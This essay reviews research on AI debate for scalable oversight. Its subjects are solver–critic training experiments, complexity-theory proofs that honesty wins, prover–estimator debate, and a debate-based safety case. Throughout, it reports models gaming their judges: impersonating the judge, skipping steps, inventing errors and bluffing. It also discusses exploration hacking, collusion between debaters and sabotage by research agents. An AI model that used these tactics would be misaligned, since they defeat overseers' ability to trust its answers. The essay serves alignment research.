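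For each problem, the researchers pick one turn at random, have the model write several versions of it, and continue the debate from each one until the judge gives a verdict. Training then makes the versions that earned higher rewards more likely. The solver chooses its own answer and the critic never has to defend one, whereas the debaters in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* had to defend whichever answer they were given.

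After training, a developer would keep only the solver's first response. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say the critic may therefore lie, as long as the solver ends up giving correct answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. Their aim is more modest than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped both players would be honest at every equilibrium.

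### Measuring errors in both directions

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. It uses four counts: right answers approved (TP), wrong answers rejected (TN), wrong answers approved (FP) and right answers rejected (FN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

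A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The researchers treated a falling score during training as judge hacking. These invented figures show how the score behaves when 70 answers out of 100 are right:

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Judge accuracy | MCC | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 81% | 0.53 | 50 points |
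| Solver fools the judge | 70 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 73% | 0.27 | 10 points |
| Critic fools the judge | 28 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 55% | 0.30 | 30 points |

In the first row, the score is (63 × 18 − 12 × 7) / √(75 × 70 × 30 × 25), or 1,050 / 1,984. The last column is Youden's J, which Elasky and colleagues also used. It measures how much the solver gains by being right.

The last two rows show why judge accuracy can be a poor guide to training. The judge is less accurate when the critic fools it than when the solver does, but the solver has three times as much to gain from a right answer. The MCC shows a problem in both cases but hardly distinguishes between them. The researchers also measured the solver's accuracy, which is a better check on what the solver has learned from training.

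### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge's MCC declined steadily. With the critic, the MCC took much longer to decline, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

| Source of the solver's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
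|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Training on true answers shows roughly what a perfect judge could achieve. Using the unrounded figures, debate recovered this share of the gap between the first row and the last:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 0.45

The 45% figure is rough because the bottom row comes from a single run. If the true peak for that method were 75.9%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate peaked higher than the other method that used the judge. They warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

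A two-point gain in peak accuracy is as small as the gains that made critics doubt debate in earlier studies. But a developer needs true answers to find the peak and stop training there. Without them, the developer would probably train for too long, and the solver trained without a critic would lose accuracy while its reward went up. The proponents' reply is therefore right about this experiment, because a modest difference in peak accuracy came with a large difference in what later training rewarded.

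The experiment gives less support to the reply about trends. In 2024, the Google DeepMind team hoped the judge would become more accurate as the debaters trained. In the 2026 runs, debate kept the judge from getting worse, but Kenton and colleagues do not report that it improved the judge.

### How the solver fooled the judge

The solver without a critic learned to write in an authoritative tone, skip steps and declare some problems flawed. It also began to insert text that impersonated another participant, such as the judge. This text appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge also became less careful, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate version, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but impersonation and the other tricks did not become established.

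A developer might block the cruder of these tricks with a filter or better instructions, which would be simpler than debate. Kenton and colleagues tried two other simple remedies. In one, the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one. The solver learned to fool this judge even faster, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. In the other, the solver had to present its work in short numbered steps. The solver's accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell quickly.

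A judge protected against known tricks can still approve ordinary wrong answers that look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained models on school mathematics using a model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge approved more and more answers while accuracy stayed flat, and the mistakes also fooled judges from other model families.

Kenton and colleagues compared the solver's rewards on the training problems with its rewards on held-out ones. When rewards came from true answers, the solver did much better on the training problems. When they came from the judge, the difference was much smaller, so the ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across all questions, while each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few problems on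 which the judge is easy to fool could teach a model habits that it uses everywhere.

In their post, Kenton and colleagues say they care about judge hacking mainly because they worry that a model rewarded often enough for getting around its instructions will come to do so in general. They see debate mainly as a way to prevent supervisors from mistakenly giving such rewards, and less as a way to train on special tests of honesty.

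### Whether slower training explains the result

Debate may have delayed the hacking partly because the solver learned more slowly and so needed more steps to find the judge's weaknesses. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so the main comparison has no baseline trained at debate's slower pace.

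Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that the debaters had stopped changing much. They had solvers face critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training, because a win rate can also stay steady when both players improve equally fast. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the solver for roughly the first 40%. After that, neither made consistent progress against the other, and the players did not keep abandoning and rediscovering the same strategies.

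So the solver did not seem to be slowly learning the baseline's tricks. This result is also the closest the experiment came to observing an equilibrium. But the experiment compared only neighbouring versions of the same model, so it can't rule out a better strategy that neither player found. Training a baseline at the lower learning rate would be a simpler way to settle whether the solver was just learning more slowly.

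Preliminary runs suggest that the critic also has to keep learning. When Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic, the results were no better than the baseline's. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that selecting the strongest critiques added little to using ordinary ones. Possibly a solver in training can gradually learn to get past a fixed critic, whereas selecting among solutions it has already written doesn't train it. Allowing draws didn't beat the baseline either. This is weak evidence against the hope that undecided verdicts would make training safer, although the researchers give few details of these runs.

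### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

The researchers weakened the judge to see what happens when it has to rely on the debaters. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its written response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. The solver learned to fool the weakened judge sooner.

Adding the critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. With the rebuttal, a solver trained against the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as one trained against the normal judge with a critic and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no difference in preliminary runs. These results are more favorable to longer debates than the earlier tests with prompted models. In those tests, extra rounds had little effect, and Khan and colleagues' weaker judges sometimes did worse with extra rounds.

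The transcripts are less encouraging. The critic mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, for example by claiming the solver had said things it hadn't. The solver's rebuttals became more emphatic and accusatory. Still, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. Kenton and colleagues see this as tentative support for extra rounds, but admit that neither player behaved as they had hoped.

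Kenton and colleagues emphasise the gap in ability between the solver and the judge when explaining judge hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, suggests that the judge's own ability may matter more. Wang trained small models on school mathematics without a critic, in 12 pairings of solver and judge. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong before training were fooled less by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). But 12 pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap, and only one judge was smaller than its solver. Either explanation gives developers good reason to improve the judge if they can.

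### Models told to give wrong answers

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether rewards could overcome bad instructions. They told the solver to give a wrong final answer. At first it did, and its solutions sometimes revealed this plan. As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems. Its peak accuracy was about the same as with normal instructions.

This happened with and without a critic, so it shows the effect of the reward more than any benefit specific to debate. As before, debate's advantage was that the solver peaked higher and the judge stayed reliable for longer.

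In further runs with the weakened judge, the researchers told the critic to mislead as well, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones. The solver again reached about the same peak accuracy. Training did not stop the critic from inventing errors or the judge from believing them. The rewards gave the critic no reason to stop, because a false accusation that persuades the judge earns the same reward as a true one.

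Training also overrode instructions to be honest. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to be an honest broker and to confirm any solution it found correct. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end. In another prompt, they asked for the strongest case against the solution, and the critic behaved the same way after training. When an instruction conflicts with the reward, then, the trained critic follows the reward, whether or not the instruction favours honesty.

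The researchers acknowledge that these were mild tests of misalignment. An instruction is easy to unlearn, but a lasting aim acquired during earlier training might be harder to remove. Debate also relies on both players trying to win. In their post, Kenton and colleagues say that models that were already misaligned could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that do not collude and training them in a way that does not reward collusion.

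### Why the critic needed a word limit

In all the successful runs, the critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew much longer. The judge was biased towards long responses, so the critic soon won on almost every problem, and the solver's accuracy collapsed.

The solver had nothing left to learn from, because if the critic wins whatever the solver writes, the solver's reward is close to zero for both right and wrong answers. In the terms of the table above, the gap in approval rates had disappeared. The game was still constant-sum and still rewarded the critic for finding real mistakes, but exploiting the judge's bias was easier.

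Kenton and colleagues conclude that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. In their post, they go further and suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something else in the training prevents it. Debate might prevent this, but it also adds a second player that could fool the judge.

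The critic also has the advantage of reading the solution before choosing its attack, while the solver has to write something that will survive any attack. The team partly welcomes this, because it forces the solver to make its reasoning very clear. But if the judge can't tell real flaws from invented ones, clear reasoning may not protect a correct solution.

A word limit fixes the imbalance, but some mistakes take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a judge that is weaker than the solver. If the critic can't explain a mistake, it can't stop the solver from making it. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic used more emphatic language and occasionally dominated, although the solver's accuracy remained stable. The researchers would like to find rules that allow fuller arguments without letting the critic dominate.

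In a separate experiment with known answers and a fixed solver, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic when the judge reached the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly under this reward, although it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded only for the correctness of its own assessment. So it could learn to recognise the truth but had trouble getting the judge to accept it. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

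This result is some evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The claim is about what the judge will believe, and here a critic that was arguing for the truth, and was directly rewarded for conveying it, had little success. The task may have been unusually hard, though. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Finding a flaw in the reasoning therefore wasn't always enough, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

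### A parallel experiment in which the critic kept cheating

Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, using easier competition mathematics problems. The debaters were copies of a mid-sized open model from Alibaba's Qwen series, and the main judge was a much smaller model from Meta. The solver trained with a critic did better than one trained by the judge alone, but worse than one trained on true answers. Kenton and colleagues discuss the experiment because the solver's accuracy rose during training while the critic increasingly exploited the judge.

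In that experiment, the critic learned to condemn solutions harshly whether or not they were correct. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and in the longer version of the game its agreement with the truth dropped sharply after 50 training steps. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was as strong as the debaters. The results come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort improving the debate prompts than the baseline prompts.

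The third row of the table above suggests how a solver can improve while its judge gets worse. A judge who approves 40% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones rejects most right answers, but a solver still does better by being right. As long as the critic's false attacks work less well on correct solutions than on incorrect ones, training continues to favour correct solutions. This is the clearest case for separating judge accuracy from incentives, because a developer looking only at the judge's verdicts would have concluded that the training had failed.

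However, the critic is still learning, and if it becomes equally good at discrediting right and wrong answers, the solver loses its incentive to be right. This apparently happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

The two teams explain the cheating differently. The team that observed it blames the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and has the last word. Kenton and colleagues' main debates used both rules too, but the judge stayed reliable for much longer, so these rules can't be the whole explanation.

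Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions, which they think is why the other team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own model still had to learn both how to solve the problems and how to criticise solutions. A critic that has little left to learn about finding mistakes may gain more from learning to sound convincing, though neither experiment tested this.

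Two other differences probably matter. Kenton and colleagues' critic had to be much briefer, and their normal judge could reason at length before voting. Their results suggest that both helped, since the critic took over when it had no word limit and bluffed more when the judge was weaker. In their review of this work, Carro and colleagues call debate a promising way to train models but say that preventing judge exploitation is an open challenge.

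### Setting the rules without an answer key

Kenton and colleagues never used the true answers to set rewards in their debates, but they did use them to measure accuracy, which collapsed without a word limit and stayed high with one. A developer training a model on open-ended research would have to choose the rules without that information.

A developer could still notice some failures without knowing the correct answers. For example, a critic that wins nearly every debate while its responses get longer is probably exploiting the judge. The slower failure in the parallel experiment would be harder to recognise, because a judge who rejects more solutions each week may be falling for false criticism, or the critic may be getting better at finding real mistakes.

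In their post, Kenton and colleagues suggest studying tasks without clear answers with smaller models, using a stronger model that takes no part in training as a stand-in for the truth. Researchers could then find out which rules keep the judge reliable on these tasks. No stronger model would be available for the most capable models, so developers would have to assume that rules tested on weaker models still work.

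## Proofs that honesty wins and an attempt to train the game

Training runs last a limited time, so they can't show whether honesty would still win once both players had learned everything the game rewards. Several proofs address this by showing that honest debaters can win under stated conditions. All of them rely on a judge who reliably answers the small questions left at the end of a debate. When two researchers tried to train models to play one of these games, the models barely learned it.

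### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

Irving and colleagues supported their 2018 claim about lies and refutations with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. By itself, such a program can solve the class of problems called P. If one model gives it an answer with a proof it can check, it can settle the problems in a larger class, NP. Each extra round of argument and reply lets it settle more problems. With a polynomial number of rounds and perfect play, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

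Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 1 to 16, when there are six. Bob disputes this, so Alice has to give a count for each half, and she says four and three. Four is right for the lower half, but the upper half contains only 11 and 13. Bob challenges the upper half, and Alice now claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob challenges the second of these ranges, then the range from 15 to 16, and Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses.

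The judge did some addition and tested one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a dispute about the number of primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds. If Alice had given the true count, Bob would have had no false number to pursue, so her best strategy is to tell the truth.

However, Bob has to know the right count for every range, and nobody knows a fast way to find it for large numbers. The theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE. Still, they took the result as a reason to hope that a weak judge need not limit what debate can achieve.

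### Flaws that neither debater can find

A liar can take advantage of an opponent with limited computing power. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after seeing it in debates they ran between people. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both debaters that the claim is false, but no known fast method finds the factors. Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that exactly one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. If he guesses, Alice divides that range into ten more. After five rounds, the chance that he has picked the right range every time is one in 100,000.

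*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. Alice has to give every step in enough detail that a person could in principle check it all. Bob points to a faulty step, and the person checks only that. The paper proves that the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is. For example, if a model drafted a legal contract, a person would read the same number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

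The drawback is that a model has to be able to produce such an argument. A programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, whereas the original game was appealing because the debaters could go straight to the disputed part.

An opponent may not be necessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends efficient proof systems with a single prover to computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

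### Making the prover bet against the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to the game in which debaters follow one line of argument, but changed the second debater's task. Bob now only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw using Bob's probability then produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
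2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together. Another random draw turns these into a set of true and false subclaims, which makes the main claim true or false. Alice wins or loses the gap between this result and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she named the right direction.
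4. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the players repeat the last two steps with it.
5. In the final round, the human judge answers the remaining question, and that answer settles Alice's last bet.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise every round. Suppose Alice correctly claims that a program works, because both halves of it work. The stakes double each time, so the opening reward is worth up to 0.25, the bet on Bob's consistency up to 0.5, and the bet on the judge's answer up to 1. These are Alice's average earnings against four versions of Bob:

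| What Bob says | Opening | Consistency | Judge's answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the program and for both halves | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 20% for the program, then 100% for both halves | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the program, then 60% for each half | 0.05 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 20% for the program, then 100% for one half and 20% for the other | 0.05 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

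Bob loses least by telling the truth. If he starts with a lie and later corrects it, he is penalized for the difference between his two statements. If he never corrects it, he is penalized when the judge contradicts him.

Now suppose the program doesn't work because one of its ten parts is broken, and neither player can tell which. Bob gives the program no chance of working and each part a 90% chance. Alice can pick a part and bet that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten, the part works and she wins 0.1. One time in ten, it is broken and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. She could profit only by knowing more than Bob about where the flaw is, and a flaw hidden from both of them gives her no such advantage.

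The protocol has a weakness when a conclusion depends on many subclaims at once. Suppose a program works but would fail if any of its 100 parts did. Bob can claim that the program has only a 20% chance of working and give each part a 0.8% chance of being the broken one. Whichever part Alice picks, Bob's error is tiny. If the stakes only double each round, she earns 0.058 in total, and Bob does better by lying than by telling the truth. Raising the stakes a hundredfold each round would fix this but cut Alice's opening reward for the right answer to at most 0.0001.

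The proof therefore requires the honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is a fixed number. The same number sets how fast the stakes grow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Even if a sixth of all the studies were badly flawed, most would still support the drug. In this example, *ρ* is 4. A long mathematical proof is much less stable because one bad step ruins the conclusion, and they suggest that a computer should check such proofs instead.

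When Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it, even if it is correct. This makes the protocol less useful but doesn't reward false answers. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined the project found and fixed the error.

### Whether honesty is the only strategy that wins

The 2023 proof shows that an honest debater has a winning strategy, but not that a dishonest one can't do equally well. Even if honesty is the only strategy that wins, training may not find it.

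*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a forum post, considers a judge who is easily fooled. Its author imagines someone who asks an AI for a short travel route and approves any route the AI calls "democratic" without checking the distance. The author assumes that people can see such mistakes when someone explains them well, so every bad argument has a good rebuttal. In the proposed game, a player earns one point for convincingly rebutting the opponent and loses two points if the opponent then rebuts that argument.

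The larger penalty is meant to make a beaten player concede. If a player lost only one point for a rebutted lie, another lie would still gain points on average, because the debate could end before the opponent answered. With a 10% chance of ending after each turn, the lie would earn one point and lose 0.9 on average. With a two-point penalty, it would lose 1.8 on average.

Rohin Shah replied in the comments that this scoring could make things worse. The first player could open with a lie, and the second might concede for fear that the first would answer its honest rebuttal with a dishonest one. He argued that honesty is already an equilibrium under ordinary zero-sum scoring. It is the only equilibrium if the liar runs out of convincing replies before the debate ends, because the honest player then has the last word.

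But if every argument has a convincing reply, honest or not, the players cannot tell honesty from dishonesty by how well it does. Shah concluded that no scoring rule based on the judge's reactions could then make honesty the only equilibrium. The post's author accepted this and came to think the case for the new scoring was weak, but still hoped that true rebuttals would be easier to find than false ones, in which case training might reach honesty first. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment gives reason not to rely on this, because without a word limit the critic easily learned to win with false criticism.

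Prover-estimator debate comes closer to ruling out dishonest equilibria. Its theorem covers a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then gives his best response. If the arguments are stable and within Alice's ability on nearly all questions, Alice's answers are right more than 1 − 5*ε* of the time at every such equilibrium, where *ε* depends on how often those conditions fail. With *ε* at 1%, she is right more than 95% of the time. This is an average over questions, and the reward in a single debate may still favour the wrong answer.

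*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a successor that removes both limits. Following the rules honestly is a dominant strategy, so Bob can choose his best response without knowing how Alice plans to lie. The guarantee also applies to each question separately. But the paper proves that if people's judgements are available only by asking for them, the number of queries any protocol needs to find a flawed subclaim grows like *ρ* raised to the number of levels in the argument. With *ρ* at 4 and five levels, that is about 1,000 queries, compared with 100,000 for random guessing among ten subclaims at each level.

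Neither guarantee shows that training will produce these players. In the 2025 proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a good Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. This construction proves that a good Bob exists and doesn't need much more computing power than Alice, but his size grows about eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so Alice has to keep her lists short. They point out that nobody could run the procedure, because each correction requires the true answers. A developer would need a different method to find a good Bob.

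### Training the game on QuALITY

In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) used reinforcement learning to try to find such players. Their questions came from QuALITY, the reading test used in many of the earlier experiments. The prover broke down a claim such as "this answer is correct", the estimator gave probabilities, and the prover then chose where to continue. At the end of each line of argument, a much stronger model, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash, checked the remaining claim several times and took a majority vote.

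Both players started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small open model from Meta. Training lasted up to 100 iterations. The estimator learned after every iteration from the stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, and its penalty was the squared error of each probability it gave. The prover learned after every fifth iteration from rewards for finding the estimator's mistakes and for arguments that led to correct answers.

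Neither player improved much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no upward trend, and its errors varied widely from one iteration to the next. The prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. Guan and Hou also found that the prover's writing had hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with three and eight billion parameters didn't clearly do better. The larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations.

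In a transcript from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's subclaims didn't follow from the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou compare the failure with what the theory assumes:

| The theory assumes | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| A well-calibrated estimator | Errors stayed large and erratic |
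| Stable arguments | Subclaims drifted away from the original claim |
| Players that respond well to each other | The prover hardly changed |
| A reliable final check | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

They blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn, and call the failure structural rather than a result of scale. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The prover learned only after every fifth iteration, so it got about 20 updates in 100 iterations and barely changed. It never became good enough to show which behaviour the game rewards. The abstract says that the players learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that changed so little and mostly lost can't have learned to do this very well.

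Guan and Hou acknowledge many of these limits. They used small models and shallow arguments, and they did not test for obfuscated arguments, which the protocol was designed to handle. They suggest first making the final check more consistent, then training the estimator alone until it is well calibrated, and only then training both players together.

The experiment is still useful evidence against assuming that a trained model will behave as a theorem predicts. Even with a much stronger model labeling the subclaims, the estimator did not become the calibrated player described in the proof, perhaps partly because those labels were unreliable. A much more capable model did learn from the simpler game in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, which had one solution and one short criticism. Prover-estimator debate may need a model that can already write coherent arguments and give sensible probabilities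 before training on the game's incentives can improve it.

### What a developer would have to show

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what else would have to be true for a developer to rely on such a game. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the company by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for about 12 hours at a time, and the developer keeps training it through debate while it is in use.

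The developer would have to defend four claims: that the agent has learned to play the game well, that playing well means giving correct answers, that its error rate stays low in use, and that the remaining errors can't add up to a disaster. A theorem about equilibrium mainly supports the second claim.

A developer who claims that the models play well would have to show that training reached an approximate equilibrium. Rewards that have stopped rising are only weak evidence of this, because training can get stuck. Computers can efficiently solve small Stackelberg games in which every strategy fits in a table, but that is little evidence about large neural networks. A model might also know something from experience that it could explain step by step only in an enormously long argument.

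The model may also deliberately avoid trying a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, both debaters might avoid a strong counterargument that they would rather people didn't know. One possible test is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably wasn't missing any strong replies. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they call this a major gap.

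They also question whether a tree of subclaims can always lead to the truth. An agent might define a word differently in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks right but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only one subclaim could miss this. In some other versions of debate, the opponent can cross-examine Alice about such inconsistencies, but in prover-estimator debate Bob can only give probabilities.

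Finally, the judge mustn't make systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out during training, but they worry about mistakes that people make consistently because of biases or faulty reasoning, and about a model judge that imitates people inaccurately. To measure these errors, they propose running trial debates on questions with known answers, such as mathematics, so their argument from incentives depends on a test of judge accuracy. They admit that such a test may not carry over to other subjects, and that they don't know how rare errors would need to be. They don't think anyone could make a strong safety case from the sketch today.

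### When the judge gets the last step wrong

In the counting game, one systematic error by the judge can make lying the best strategy. Suppose the judge believes that 91 is prime and is right about every other number up to 128. There are 31 primes in this range, but Alice says 32. She gives the true count for every range that doesn't contain 91 and adds one to the count for every range that does. An honest Bob follows the error down to 91, which is 7 × 13, but the judge sides with Alice. If Alice gives the true count of 31, a dishonest Bob can lead the judge to 91 and win.

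This result is consistent with the theorems. In the formal proofs, the correct answer is whatever follows from the judge's answers to the final questions, so if the judge counts 91 as prime, the correct answer is 32. The proofs guarantee that good debaters will tell the judge what the judge would conclude after a complete review, but whether that conclusion is true depends on the judge.

The proofs handle random error much better. Suppose a judge answers a final question correctly two times in three, independently each time. The majority of three answers is right 74% of the time, and with enough answers it is almost always right. But if the judge is right only one time in three, repetition lowers accuracy, and the majority of three answers is right 26% of the time.

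According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues proved a related result in 2026. They showed that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury may reduce this risk. In the counting game, a jury would help if most of its members knew that 91 is 7 × 13.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* had already raised the problem in 2019. It left open how gracefully debate fails as the judge becomes less than ideal, and warned that a losing debater might complicate the argument on purpose, because confusion makes the verdict more random. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) required a debate's checking procedure to be robust to both noise and systematic error.

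Stable arguments can tolerate some errors, but the formal guarantee weakens as arguments get deeper. If *ρ* is 4, a 1% chance of error in each final answer allows up to a 4% chance one level up and 64% three levels up. The guarantee does not cover a question that the judge always gets wrong, although an argument that rests on many independent studies might still hold despite one such mistake.

Proponents are right that the incentives can be good even when the judge's accuracy on the whole question is poor. A judge that does not know how many primes there are in a given range can still reward the right count if it can test whether a single number is prime. Low accuracy in direct judging therefore does not count against the theorems. Incentives and accuracy are even less closely linked in prover-estimator debate, because its reward has to favour the truth only on average.

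But the theorems give little support to the kind of debate used in most of the experiments. In those debates, the judge read a whole exchange and decided who had won, and no rule narrowed the dispute to one step that the judge could check. Even a narrow dispute doesn't help if the judge can't follow it. Liu and colleagues note that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. In Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles, the honest debater often pointed out the decisive flaw and still lost.

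Claims about incentives therefore still depend on the judge's accuracy at the final step. A developer who relies on one of these proofs would have to test the judge on the questions where trained debaters end up, not just measure its average accuracy on ordinary questions, because trained debaters will look for questions that the judge gets wrong and steer the debate towards them.
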